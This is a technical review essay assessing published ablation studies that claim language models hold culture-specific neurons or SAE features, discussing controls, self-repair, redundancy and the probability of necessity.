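By this measure, Mexico's neurons matter no more for Spain than for Indonesia. Disabling Spain's neurons moved Mexico up by about four places, which is better evidence of a link between the two countries. The link between the two Koreas is even stronger, though the original ranking hardly shows it.

Yamamoto and colleagues also report that scores always fell more for countries in the same region as the disabled neurons' country than for the rest. The gap was large for the UK, with mean ranks of 5.42 inside Europe and 9.54 outside, but negligible for Indonesia, at 8.97 and 9.00. Ranks also omit the size of the drops, so a country ranked first could have lost 20 points or 2. These results are for everyday knowledge; on NormAd, disabling one country's neurons produced no clear pattern across countries.

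## What the published cultural ablations show

Yamamoto and colleagues tested non-cultural tasks alongside the cultural ones, so readers can calculate selectivity from their scores. Four other studies of culture did not test non-cultural tasks, so the case for selectivity in each depends on a comparison with random features, with other cultures, or with the same prompt when part of it is missing. The effects these four studies report range from a near-total collapse to no change.

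### The collapse at layer 23

Zou and colleagues found the largest effect. They removed the top 1, 5 or 10 SAE features from Gemma-2-9B, one layer at a time, and tested the model on four-option questions about 14 cultures. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed features from layers 0–10 or 35–40, but it dropped sharply for layers 22–26. Removing ten features at layer 23 lowered it from about 0.57 to 0.31. Removing ten random features made little difference at any layer. According to the abstract, removing the cultural features "selectively degrades performance on culturally conditioned tasks".

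The 26-point drop is too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of the difference would be about two points even with only 1,000 questions. But the results don't support the word "selectively", because every test question was cultural. They don't show whether the ablated model could still do arithmetic, or answer any multiple-choice question at all.

The size of the drop makes this more pressing. The ablation cut accuracy from 0.57 to 0.31, where chance is 0.25, removing 81% of the model's above-chance performance. When Yamamoto and colleagues disabled 8,087 neurons throughout Gemma-3-12B, the loss on BLEnD was 67%. Ablating ten features at a single layer could cause a larger loss than that if all cultural information passed through them, or if the model needed them to answer questions of any kind. Zou and colleagues excluded the smaller Gemma-2-2B because its multiple-choice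 accuracy was only around 25%, and the ablated 9B model scores just six points higher.

### The case for a cultural bottleneck

The layer profile is probably the best argument for Zou and colleagues' reading. The early layers are among the most resilient to ablation. If removing any ten strong features broke the model, removing them in early layers should do at least as much damage as elsewhere, because the error has more of the network to pass through. Removing ten features did more harm than removing one, but the effect levelled off, which they take as a sign that a few features carry most of the cultural information. They also report that accuracy starts to fall at nearly the same layer for almost every country.

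These results would also fit a layer that handles the multiple-choice format. To answer the sport question, the model has to match "soccer" to its letter and bring that letter to the end of the prompt. Later layers might compensate for an ablation before that stage, and an ablation after it would come too late to change the answer. Every question needs this step, so the critical layer would be the same for every country. Running the same 42-layer sweep on CommonsenseQA would show whether the dip between layers 22 and 26 is specific to cultural questions.

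The result for Llama-3.1-8B is harder to reconcile with a bottleneck for abstract cultural knowledge. Zou and colleagues place its critical layer at layer 4 of 32, but they attribute the resilience of Gemma's early layers to features that encode lower-level properties. A detector for the country's name is therefore a more likely candidate at layer 4 than a feature for cultural knowledge. This is a guess, but a reading test with country names, like the one in the CULNIG study, could check it.

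### How little the random features changed

Zou and colleagues matched the random features to the cultural features only by number. That match is especially weak because, for each layer of Gemma, they used the 16,384-feature SAE with the fewest active features per token. The contrast in their plot, where one curve is flat and the other falls by half, is therefore less decisive than it looks.

If 20 SAE features are active at a typical token, ten features chosen at random will include an active one at only about 1.2% of tokens, whereas the ten most active features at a token make up half of those the SAE detects there.

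If the ablation removes features by projection, as the paper's formula indicates, the random control does change the state, but only slightly. The state's component along ten random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space is about $\sqrt{10/3584}$, or 5%, of the state's length. Its component along the directions of highly active features will usually be much longer.

The flat curve for random features suggests that the ablations used projection. Replacing the state with the SAE's reconstruction would have introduced reconstruction error into the random runs too. SAEs with so few active features tend to reconstruct the state poorly, so accuracy would probably have dropped noticeably even when random features were ablated.

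It is also unclear how they ranked the ten ablated features. If they used activation alone, the set could include features that are active on any multiple-choice prompt, or features close to the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan measured.

### What steering adds

Zou and colleagues have a second line of evidence, from adding cultural features instead of removing them. They steered both models on questions about eight cultures and compared the result with steering along non-cultural features. These are the averages over the eight cultures, calculated from the individual scores:

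| Condition | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Non-cultural features | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Cultural features | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The study prints different averages. The one for another kind of steering in Llama is 0.56, even though none of the eight cultures scores below 0.58. Either the averages include other cultures or some of the averages are wrong.

In both sets of figures, steering with cultural features helps more than steering with non-cultural ones, which makes it more likely that the features are related to culture. This is only weak evidence about the ablation, because steering tests whether features are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. The steering also used features selected by both scores, at layer 25 in Gemma instead of layer 23, with a strength tuned for each culture.

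Gemma's average also rises without steering, to 0.59, when the prompt instructs the model to take the culture into account. Combining that prompt with steering gives 0.62, the same as steering alone. Zou and colleagues infer that the prompt and the features supply largely the same signal. If so, the features may mainly specify which country to answer for, while the facts about that country are stored elsewhere.

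### Runs that would test the claim

A few extra runs at layer 23, with the same ten features, would distinguish a cultural bottleneck from general damage.

| Added run | Result if the features are cultural | Result if the damage is general |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA with the features removed | Close to the intact score | A fall towards 20%, its chance level |
| The intact model on the same questions without the country | A score near 0.31 | A score well above 0.31 |
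| UK features removed, questions about Indonesia | Little change | A drop as large as on UK questions |
| Ten equally active features that are not specific to a culture | A much smaller drop | A similar collapse |
| Share of replies that name a valid option | No change | A clear fall |

The second run doesn't need an ablation. Zou and colleagues already have the questions without country names, because they used those questions to select features.

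### Perplexity that may follow language

Namazifard and Galke compared cultures with one another but measured only perplexity. They tested four models on text from six cultures (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian). In each model they zeroed the neurons for one language, the neurons for one culture, the "pure" culture neurons left after subtracting the language ones, the neurons in both the language and culture sets, and an equal number of random neurons.

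Zeroing a culture's neurons raised perplexity most on held-out text from that culture. It barely affected text from the other five cultures, and zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing only the pure culture neurons produced 76.3% of the increase from zeroing all the culture neurons. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language.

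The small effects on other cultures may not show selectivity for culture, because the texts also differ in language. A neuron for Danish word endings is rarely active on Persian text, so zeroing it would leave Persian perplexity unchanged. Zeroing a neuron for Danish customs would produce the same pattern. Subtracting the language neurons probably leaves some neurons of the word-ending kind in the pure set.

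Separating the two requires texts that combine language and culture differently:

| Text | If the neurons serve the Danish language | If they serve Danish culture |
|---|---|---|
| Danish text about Denmark | Perplexity rises | Perplexity rises |
| Danish text about Japan | Perplexity rises | Little change |
| English text about Denmark | Little change | Perplexity rises |

The published test covers the first row and compares it with text that differs in both respects.

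The models in the study have more culture neurons for Persian and Danish than for English, although they were surely trained on far more text about English-speaking countries. This makes the language explanation more plausible. Namazifard and Galke suggest that models use more capacity for languages with less training data. A simpler possibility is that an entropy score selects more neurons for a language that differs from the rest of the sample.

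They also turned survey questions into text. A German item about whether family is important or unimportant in one's life becomes a set of complete sentences, one per response, and each sentence counts as a cultural statement. If the corpus does include both answers, low perplexity on those sentences shows that the model can predict German survey prose, but not whether it has learned what Germans think.

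The perplexity increases are also hard to compare between cultures because they are in raw units. If an ablation raises perplexity by 25%, the increase is 2 for a text that starts at 8 and 10 for a text that starts at 40. The increase in log perplexity would be the same for both texts.

The search may have missed most of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models. Namazifard and Galke count 100,352, which is 28 layers times 3,584, the width of the model's state. But a percentage that Zhao and colleagues give for a vision-language model built on Qwen2.5-7B implies about 530,000 MLP neurons. If the search covered only 100,352, the Qwen result is based on about a fifth of the neurons.

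### The attempt to repeat it

When Yamamoto and colleagues applied this method to Gemma-3-12B, few Danish or German neurons remained after the subtraction. Zeroing the full sets of culture neurons raised perplexity, as expected, but barely changed scores on cultural questions in English.

They suspect that most of the selected neurons deal with language, which would explain why the two measures differ. Zeroing neurons for Danish would raise perplexity on Danish text but not affect answers to questions in English. They also object to how the method treats negative activations and tokens without cultural content. These flaws could explain why the method misses neurons that matter for culture, but not why perplexity rises specifically on the matching text.

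The failed replication is not conclusive either. BLEnD has no questions about Denmark, Germany or Russia, so zeroing the neurons for those cultures couldn't lower the model's scores much unless the neurons had some wider role. And if some neurons hold knowledge about Iran but work only on Persian text, zeroing them would not affect scores on English questions. BLEnD's short-answer questions about Iran in Persian, and about China in Chinese, would be a fairer test. If zeroing the matching neurons didn't lower those scores either, there would be little reason to connect the perplexity result with cultural knowledge.

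### Twenty-five groups in one language

Zhao and colleagues avoid the language problem by asking every question in English. Their models take images as well as text, and the questions come from CVQA, a benchmark of photographs with four-option questions from 39 country-language pairs. One photograph shows *tilgul*, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery. They merged the pairs within India, within Indonesia and across the Spanish-speaking countries, which left 25 cultural groups. They used about half of the 10,374 questions to select neurons and the rest to test the ablation.

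For each group they disabled 1% of the MLP neurons and tested the model on questions about the same group and about the others. Their own selection score, ConAct, compares how often a neuron is active for its top culture and for the runner-up. With that score, they got these results:

| Model | Accuracy change, own neurons | Accuracy change, other groups' neurons | Answers changed, own neurons | Answers changed, other groups' neurons | Answers changed, random neurons |
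|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.5 points | −0.6 points | 12.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pangea-7B | −4.3 points | −0.7 points | 13.0% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.4 points | −0.6 points | 9.6% | 7.6% | 7.0% |

In Qwen, disabling another group's neurons changed about as many answers as disabling random ones, and disabling the group's own neurons changed nearly three times as many. This is the clearest evidence in the four studies that an ablation can affect one culture more than others.

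The effect is modest, however. The intact Qwen model answers about 57% of the test questions correctly across the 25 groups, so a loss of 5.5 points removes roughly a sixth of its margin above chance.

For LLaVA, the difference between own and other neurons is 0.8 points. With about 5,200 test questions, the standard error is roughly half a point, so that difference could be due to chance. No selection method reached a one-point difference. Choosing the best of several methods on the test questions also inflates the differences slightly, but those in Qwen and Pangea are too large for this to matter much.

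### Pictures as another explanation

Unlike BLEnD, CVQA has different photographs and questions for each group. If one group's pictures include many mountains, a neuron for mountains may look like a neuron for that culture, and disabling it would lower the group's score. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations on the image as well as the words, and they mention landscapes as a possible source of differences between countries. Testing the same ablation on non-cultural questions about similar photographs, such as how many people are in the picture, would help rule out this explanation.

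Results within larger groups are less consistent. When Zhao and colleagues split India by language, the effect of disabling a group's own neurons ranged from a 3-point loss in accuracy to a 4-point gain. The gain was for Marathi, which has 101 test questions, so it amounts to about four answers. They suggest that the ablation may remove features that led the model to wrong answers, but with so few questions the gain may be due to chance.

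Among Spanish-speaking countries, accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Mexico, 5.1 for Chile and 2.3 for Uruguay. Disabling the neurons selected for Chile changed 12.0% of that country's answers, and the equivalent figure for Uruguay was 11.4%. Disabling neurons selected for other Spanish-speaking countries often changed 7.5% to 12% of a country's answers. The neurons are therefore much less selective between countries that share a language, and probably many visual features, than between countries such as Norway and Japan.

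### Whether the vision models still answered properly

Zhao and colleagues report that the ablated models mostly kept to the answer format, but they don't give the share of replies that did. If a reply mentions several options, their matching program takes the last one, because models often discuss the alternatives before giving a final answer. A reply that mentions no option counts as wrong.

The program could miss some damage because it counts a rambling reply as correct if the right option comes last. It could also exaggerate the cultural effect by counting replies without an answer as wrong.

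The comparison between groups makes both problems less serious for Qwen. If disabling 1% of the neurons often ruined the format, accuracy on questions about other groups would suffer too, but it fell by only 0.6 points.

### A feature that predicts the answer without affecting it

Arif and colleagues gave Qwen prompts that state a false norm about a country. An answer *resists* if it still follows the documented norm. One feature predicted the model's answers very well, but switching it off had no effect.

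The researchers searched Qwen-3.5-27B for SAE features that predict resistance before the model starts its answer. They scored each feature by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen resisting case above a non-resisting one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. From layer 34 of 64 onwards, the best single feature scored between 0.83 and 0.87. A classifier that used the whole state scored only slightly higher, at 0.91 to 0.92.

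Switching this feature off left resistance unchanged at 46.2%. The result differed by 0.2 points from switching off a random feature, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 2.8. That interval rules out an average effect larger than about three points in either direction, so the finding is stronger than a merely nonsignificant result. Turning the feature on raised resistance to 49.5%, and tripling its strength didn't raise resistance any further.

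Arif and colleagues conclude that the feature tracks whether the model is about to depart from what the prompt states, whether or not the statement is true. When the prompt states a true norm, the feature is active on 65% of the answers that depart from the norm and 17% of those that follow it. The feature could also easily have been mislabeled as a detector for false claims about a country, because it is active on 60% of prompts with a false norm and 19% of prompts with a true one.

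In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, no single feature predicted resistance nearly as well; the best scored 0.62 and 0.66, respectively. Even all active features together lost some of the information in the full state. Looking only at Qwen might lead an experimenter to conclude that models generally concentrate this decision in one feature.

### Cutting the route from the norm to the answer

Arif and colleagues got much larger effects by blocking attention. In an *attention knockout*, the false norm stays in the prompt, but no token after the user's message can attend to it in the chosen layers. They tested this on 400 scenarios in Llama and Gemma. Qwen's architecture doesn't allow the knockout in most layers.

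| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B, answers that resist | Gemma-3-12B, answers that resist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Norm blocked in every layer | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Norm blocked in layers 12–15 (Llama) or 18–23 (Gemma) | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| Norm never stated | 58.8% | 68.0% |

When the norm was blocked everywhere, both models answered about as well as when it was never stated. The differences are 0.8 and 1.5 points, and both intervals include zero. An ablation that also damaged the model in general would probably have pushed the score below the level reached without the norm. That level is the baseline here, as the no-country score is for a cultural feature.

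Two controls show that neither the number of blocked layers nor the loss of some text explains the effect. Blocking an equally wide band of later layers raised resistance by only 1.5 points in Llama and 2.2 in Gemma. Blocking an equally long piece of the situation in every layer lowered resistance by 4.2 points in Llama and raised it by 0.8 in Gemma.

Arif and colleagues got similar results with a different intervention, which also worked on Qwen. They replaced the model's state at the norm's tokens with its average state over the situation text. Doing this before the critical layers raised resistance to 61.0% in Llama, to 68.2% in Gemma, and from 47.0% to 76.5% in Qwen. The two methods disturb the model in different ways, so such close agreement is unlikely to be accidental.

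The false norm had mostly overridden knowledge that was still available to the models. On scenarios that Llama had answered correctly when given only the country, blocking the norm raised resistance from 25.5% to 88.9%, compared with a rise from 7.3% to 13.9% on the other scenarios. For Gemma, resistance rose from 17.6% to 85.7% on the scenarios it had answered correctly and from 7.0% to 25.8% on the others.

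### What the knockout says about culture

These results are good evidence that a stated norm reaches the answer through a limited set of layers, and that the models need this route to follow the norm. They are not evidence that a cultural feature is necessary, because the same layers also pass on true norms and might do the same for any claim in a prompt, such as a false opening time for a museum. A comparison with false statements unrelated to culture would show how general the route is.

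The method could test cultural conditioning more directly. An experimenter could take a prompt that names Indonesia but states no norm, and block attention to the sentence with the country. If the layers that matter carry only the country's identity, Llama's open answers should fall from 58.2% to the no-country score of 43.7%. Arif and colleagues did block the country in prompts with a false norm, but resistance fell by only 1.8 points in Llama and 4.2 in Gemma. The norm already dominates those answers, so the country has little effect on them.

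One of their follow-up experiments shows that a change in probabilities can overstate or understate the change in behaviour. They ranked the individual attention heads in the critical layers by how much blocking each one changed the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the one that follows the false norm. In Gemma, blocking the top eight heads produced 57% of the effect of blocking the whole band of layers on that gap, but only 21% of the effect on the model's written answers. In Llama, the top eight produced 80% of the effect on the gap and nearly all of the effect on the written answers. Namazifard and Galke's perplexity results have the same uncertainty because they include no behavioural test.

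Arif and colleagues tested the eight heads on scenarios they had not used to choose the heads, and compared them with eight random heads from the same layers. Blocking the norm in the chosen heads raised resistance by 28.5 points in Llama and 9.2 in Gemma, whereas the random heads changed it by 2.5 and −1.2. These controls rule out most of the selection effects that complicate the result at layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B.

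### Which controls each study ran

None of these studies combines a non-cultural task with questions about other cultures. Only Yamamoto and colleagues did both.

The studies mostly have different gaps, but one study's results can't simply fill the gaps in another. Zhao and colleagues have good evidence of selectivity between cultures, but it comes from neurons in vision-language models, so it can't show whether ten SAE features in Gemma-2-9B are specific to culture. The table lists what each study reports for its main ablations.

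| Ablation | Random control | Control matched for activity or size | Other cultures | Non-cultural task | Separate selection and test data | Check on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues: up to ten SAE features | Same number of features | No | No test of one culture's features on another's questions | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Namazifard and Galke: culture neurons | Same number of neurons | No | Yes, but mostly in other languages | No | Yes | Not applicable to perplexity |
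| Zhao and colleagues: 1% of MLP neurons | Same number of neurons | Partly, through neurons selected for other cultures | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but no figure |
| Arif and colleagues: one SAE feature | One feature from the same layer | No | No | No, but prompts with true norms | Yes for the prediction | Two judge models, and a count of changed answers |
| Arif and colleagues: attention to the norm | Random heads from the same layers | Yes, equally long text and an equally wide band of layers | No | No | Yes | Two judge models |

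## What a performance drop does and does not prove

An ablation experiment measures an average. Let $s(x)$ be 1 if the intact model answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $s_c(x)$ be the same for the model with the feature fixed at a replacement value $c$. The drop in accuracy is

$$\text{drop}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x)-s_c(x)\big].$$

A necessity claim is about individual answers. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, defined a quantity that fits it better, the *probability of necessity*. For an ablation, it is the probability that the model would have been wrong without the feature, given that the feature was active and the answer was right:

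$$\text{PN}=P\big(s_c(x)=0\;\big|\;z(x)>0,\ s(x)=1\big),$$

where $z(x)$ is the feature's activation on the question.

The same drop in accuracy can occur with very different values of PN. Suppose a feature is active on all of 1,000 questions, and ablating it lowers accuracy from 70% to 55%. If the ablation turned 150 right answers wrong and changed nothing else, PN is 150/700, or 21%. If it turned 300 right answers wrong and 150 wrong answers right, the drop is still 15 points, but PN is 43%. From the two accuracy scores alone, we can tell only that PN is between 21% and 64%.

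When Yamamoto and colleagues disabled a set of culture neurons in Gemma-3-12B, its BLEnD accuracy fell from 64.2% to 37.9%. If we treat the whole set as active on every question, the model needed it for between 41% and 97% of its original right answers, depending on how many wrong answers became right after ablation. If a quarter of them did, the figure would be 55%. Counting the answers that changed in each direction would give the exact figure.

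Lucky guesses also limit PN. A model that guesses among four options after the ablation will still get about a quarter of the questions it previously answered correctly, so PN will be about 75% even if the ablation removed all the relevant knowledge. Asking each question with the options in several orders, and counting only the answers that are right every time, excludes most lucky guesses.

### Rerunning the same question

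*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims based on ablation studies often go beyond the evidence. It uses Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a feature is more active when the model answers correctly. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether removing the feature changes the share of correct answers. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether removing the feature would have changed a particular answer.

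On this view, an ablation result belongs on the middle rung and necessity belongs on the top one. Joshi and colleagues say that a necessity claim needs "a structural model specifying what is held fixed", and that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In medicine, for example, a patient who took a drug and recovered can't also go without it, so a trial compares groups, and group averages give only a range for the probability of necessity (PN).

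Unlike with the patient, the experimenter can run a language model again on the same question, with the same weights, and change only the feature. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats a model's run as a deterministic causal system in which the prompt determines every later value. If the model always picks its most probable option, the experimenter sees both outcomes for every question and can count the cases that make up PN, apart from the few answers that rounding errors flip. If the model samples its answers at random, the experimenter can reuse the random seed or compare probabilities instead.

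Rerunning the model with a component set to zero seems to test necessity directly for a single input, because Joshi and colleagues' condition for necessity is that this change alters the output on that input. But the experimenter must choose which value replaces the feature and which other parts of the model may change in response, and different choices can give different results for the same question. The rerun also covers only the questions tested, so a broader claim still depends on how well they represent the rest.

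### What "without the feature" means

Li and Janson propose asking how well the model could have done without the component, so their method, optimal ablation, replaces it with the constant that harms performance least. In their experiments on GPT-2-small, the choice of replacement also changed which components looked important. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a matched prompt, and its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, compared with 0.91 for optimal ablation.

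Ahmad and colleagues put all the usual replacement values on one scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the feature's activations on the test prompt and on its partner. Any replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a *dose* $\lambda$:

$$v=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the feature alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

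The name detector from the earlier example has an activation of 6 on the UK sport question and 0 on the Indonesian version. Setting it to zero is a dose of −1, the same as copying in its value from the Indonesian question. Replacing it with its three-country average of 2 is a dose of −⅓. A second neuron has an activation of 5 on the UK question and 4 on the Indonesian one. Setting this neuron to zero is a dose of −9, far past the −1 that would match the Indonesian question. If the model then answers wrongly, it may have needed the neuron's usual level of about 4.5, which is not specific to the UK.

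The scale compares only two prompts, so a dose of 0 is neutral between the UK and Indonesia but not necessarily between the UK and Japan. This is another reason to take replacement values from a prompt that names no country.

The choice of what to hold fixed matters just as much. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's *total effect*, which includes the changes its removal causes in later parts of the model, from its *direct effect*, which counts only what the component itself adds to the score of an answer. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

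Suppose the right answer leads by 0.3 before the head is removed. If we remove the head and freeze the later parts of the model at their original values, the right answer falls behind by 0.2. If we let the later parts react, it still leads by 0.1. The head is therefore necessary for the right answer only when the later parts are frozen.

To test whether a model needs a feature to perform a task, researchers should let the later parts of the model change in response to the ablation, since those parts belong to the model. Freezing them tests whether the intact model used the feature to reach its answer. The model may have used the feature and still be able to perform the task without it.

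### Two features that can replace each other

Redundancy is the simplest way for an ablation to miss something the model relies on. Suppose features $A$ and $B$ both signal that the question is about the UK, each with activation 1. The table shows the lead of "soccer" over the next option in logits. In the middle column, either feature alone gives the full lead, which is $4\min(1,A+B)-1$. In the last column, their contributions add up, and the lead is $2A+2B-1$.

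| Features removed | Lead if either is enough | Lead if they add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| $A$ | 3 | 1 |
| $B$ | 3 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | −1 | −1 |

Removing $A$ or $B$ alone never changes the answer, so PN is 0 for each. Removing both makes the answer wrong, so PN is 1 for the pair. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their usual example is a window broken by two stones that hit it at once, neither of which was necessary.

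When the two features' contributions add up, recording probabilities shows the effect of each single removal even though accuracy doesn't change. With two options, a lead of 3 gives the leading option a probability of 95%, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. When either feature alone is enough, removing just one doesn't change the probabilities, and only removing both reveals the dependence.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a common standard for judging explanations of a model assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. When that assumption fails, a component's importance depends on which others are present. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as features are added. Removing all ten and then restoring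 them one at a time, in several random orders, takes fewer tests. If restoring any one of them brings the answer back, they are substitutes.

A large set can be necessary simply because it contains a smaller necessary set. The whole network, for example, is necessary for every task. A claim that ten features, or 8,000 neurons, are necessary is therefore more informative if the experimenter has tried to shrink the set and found that ablating smaller versions no longer causes the performance drop.

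Adding up the effects of single removals can also overstate their joint effect. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that can run some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 separately raised the model's loss by amounts that sum to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Removing all three together raised it by only 8.07 thousandths. For layers 7, 11 and 15, which aren't adjacent, the sum and the joint effect were almost equal, at 16.32 and 16.49. Perhaps neighbouring layers depend on each other's updates, so removing one also disrupts the others. The French features that Deng and colleagues removed had a joint effect larger than the sum, so an experimenter can't predict the effect of removing a set of components from the effects of removing each one alone.

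### Self-repair

Both features in the redundant pair were active before the ablation. A model's remaining parts may also behave differently after an ablation.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played (baseball). For most prompts and layers, the total effect of a removal was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. In the examples they show, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer than it did in the intact model. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units, so it had not learned to compensate this way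 by training with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda found similar results when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without it.

They attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to normalisation. Before producing its output, a model divides its state by a number $S$ that grows with the size of the state. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the state makes the state smaller, so $S$ falls to some $S'$ and everything that remains gets scaled up. For a head in the last layer, with direct effect $D$ on a token whose logit is $\ell$, the change in the logit is roughly

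$$\Delta\ell=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\ell-\frac{S}{S'}\,D.$$

With $\ell=15$, $D=0.5$ and a ratio of only 1.02, the gain is 0.30 and the loss is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The final scaling can therefore hide damage in a logit measurement. But it multiplies every option's logit by the same factor, so it can't change which option in a multiple-choice question has the highest logit.

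Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation for the rest. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they studied how the model judges a statement true or false. One or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose on those neurons and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution $E$ followed a straight line,

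$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what the direction contributes from other sources and $\gamma$ is its response to the core neurons. In 52 of the 68, $\gamma$ was negative. Those directions act as counterweights, opposing the core neurons in the intact model and easing off in proportion when the core signal weakens.

On this account, no backup has to switch on. Suppose a UK feature raises the lead of "soccer" by 3 and triggers an opposing effect that lowers it by 1. Removing the feature removes both effects, so the lead falls by 2, and someone who knew only about the 3 would think the model had repaired itself. The straight lines predicted results at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. However, the law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and they selected the directions for their link to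 words about truth and falsity, so cultural questions may work differently.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports results that only partly fit the counterweight account. The experiment removed ten information-retrieving attention heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. A standing suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal, as the account would predict, but the net contribution of backup heads grew. This growth did not appear when the experimenters cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads, so the loss of the retrieval heads must affect the backup heads by a less direct route.

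Compensation may also affect the comparison with random features. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that, in an image model, compensation depends on the content of the removed block rather than the size of the disturbance. If language models behave the same way, removing cultural features could trigger compensation that removing equally strong random features does not, and the measured selectivity would be too low.

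### Split and absorbed features

An SAE can also spread one concept over several features. With a larger dictionary, a single feature for the UK may split into features for British food, sport and politics. Removing the food feature then leaves the model's answers about British sport unchanged.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using features for the first letter of a word. A feature for words that begin with S can stay off at "short" because a feature for "short" encodes the first letter instead.

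The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to fold a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose the model represents a question about British food as $u+f$, where $u$ stands for the UK, $f$ for British food, and both are perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with one feature for each needs two activations of 1, so a penalty on total activation is 2. A single feature along $(u+f)/\sqrt2$ reproduces the same state with an activation of $\sqrt2$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. If British food never appears without the UK, the SAE can therefore reduce its penalty by folding the UK into the food feature and leaving the general UK feature off for these questions.

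An experimenter who then removes the "UK feature" will change nothing on the food questions and may conclude that they don't depend on the country, even though a feature with a different label carries the country information. Checking the UK feature's activation on every test question would catch this. PN excludes such questions automatically because it counts only those on which the feature was active, whereas the average drop includes them. To test the concept itself, the experimenter has to remove the absorbing features too, or project out the direction $u$.

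Removing every feature in the SAE's dictionary would still leave the reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) treats the SAE's relative accuracy, $1-\lVert\hat a-a\rVert/\lVert a\rVert$, as a limit on what an analysis of its features can establish. If ablating features of an SAE with an accuracy of 0.7 doesn't lower performance, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model can do without the concept.

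### Necessary for some other reason

A performance drop can be repeatable and occur on every question without being evidence about culture. A feature that carries the option letter to the end of the prompt, or one that detects the country's name, might have a PN close to 1 on BLEnD. Such features are necessary for the task as oxygen is necessary for a house fire, but an investigator wouldn't name oxygen as the cause. PN therefore can't replace the comparison tasks, and the experimenter should compute it for those too.

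Researchers can easily mistake a feature's role even when it has a label. They often ask a language model to describe a feature and then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that such scores can be high even on random structure. A convincing label like "British traditions" therefore doesn't show that the model has learned any such unit.

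A random dictionary would be a more direct control for this than random features from the same SAE. The experimenter could build a dictionary from random directions, or train one on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and use the same scoring method to choose ten "UK features" from it. Removing those directions from the real model would show how much damage the selection method can do without a meaningful dictionary. If removing the real SAE's features does no more damage, the SAE has added nothing to the test.

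### What removing a language takes away

Studies of language features show that whether a feature is necessary depends heavily on the task. Languages are easier to study than cultures because parallel translations keep the content constant.

Deng and colleagues removed the two SAE features most specific to a language and measured the loss on text in ten languages. The loss rose far more for the targeted language than for the others. The features also respond to context, since the Spanish features became more active on a French or Korean noun when a Spanish phrase came before it. Deng and colleagues conclude that removing the features takes away abilities in only one language, but they measured how well the model predicted text.

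In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found 540 language-specific features in Llama-3.2-1B. Suppressing the features for one language raised perplexity mainly in that language. They also tested the model on XWinograd, where it must choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so chance is 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

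| Features suppressed | Same-language questions, intact model | Same language, all layers | Same language, layers 3–13 | English questions, all layers (intact 81.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.3 | 52.0 | 80.8 | 52.0 |
| French | 65.1 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 81.2 |
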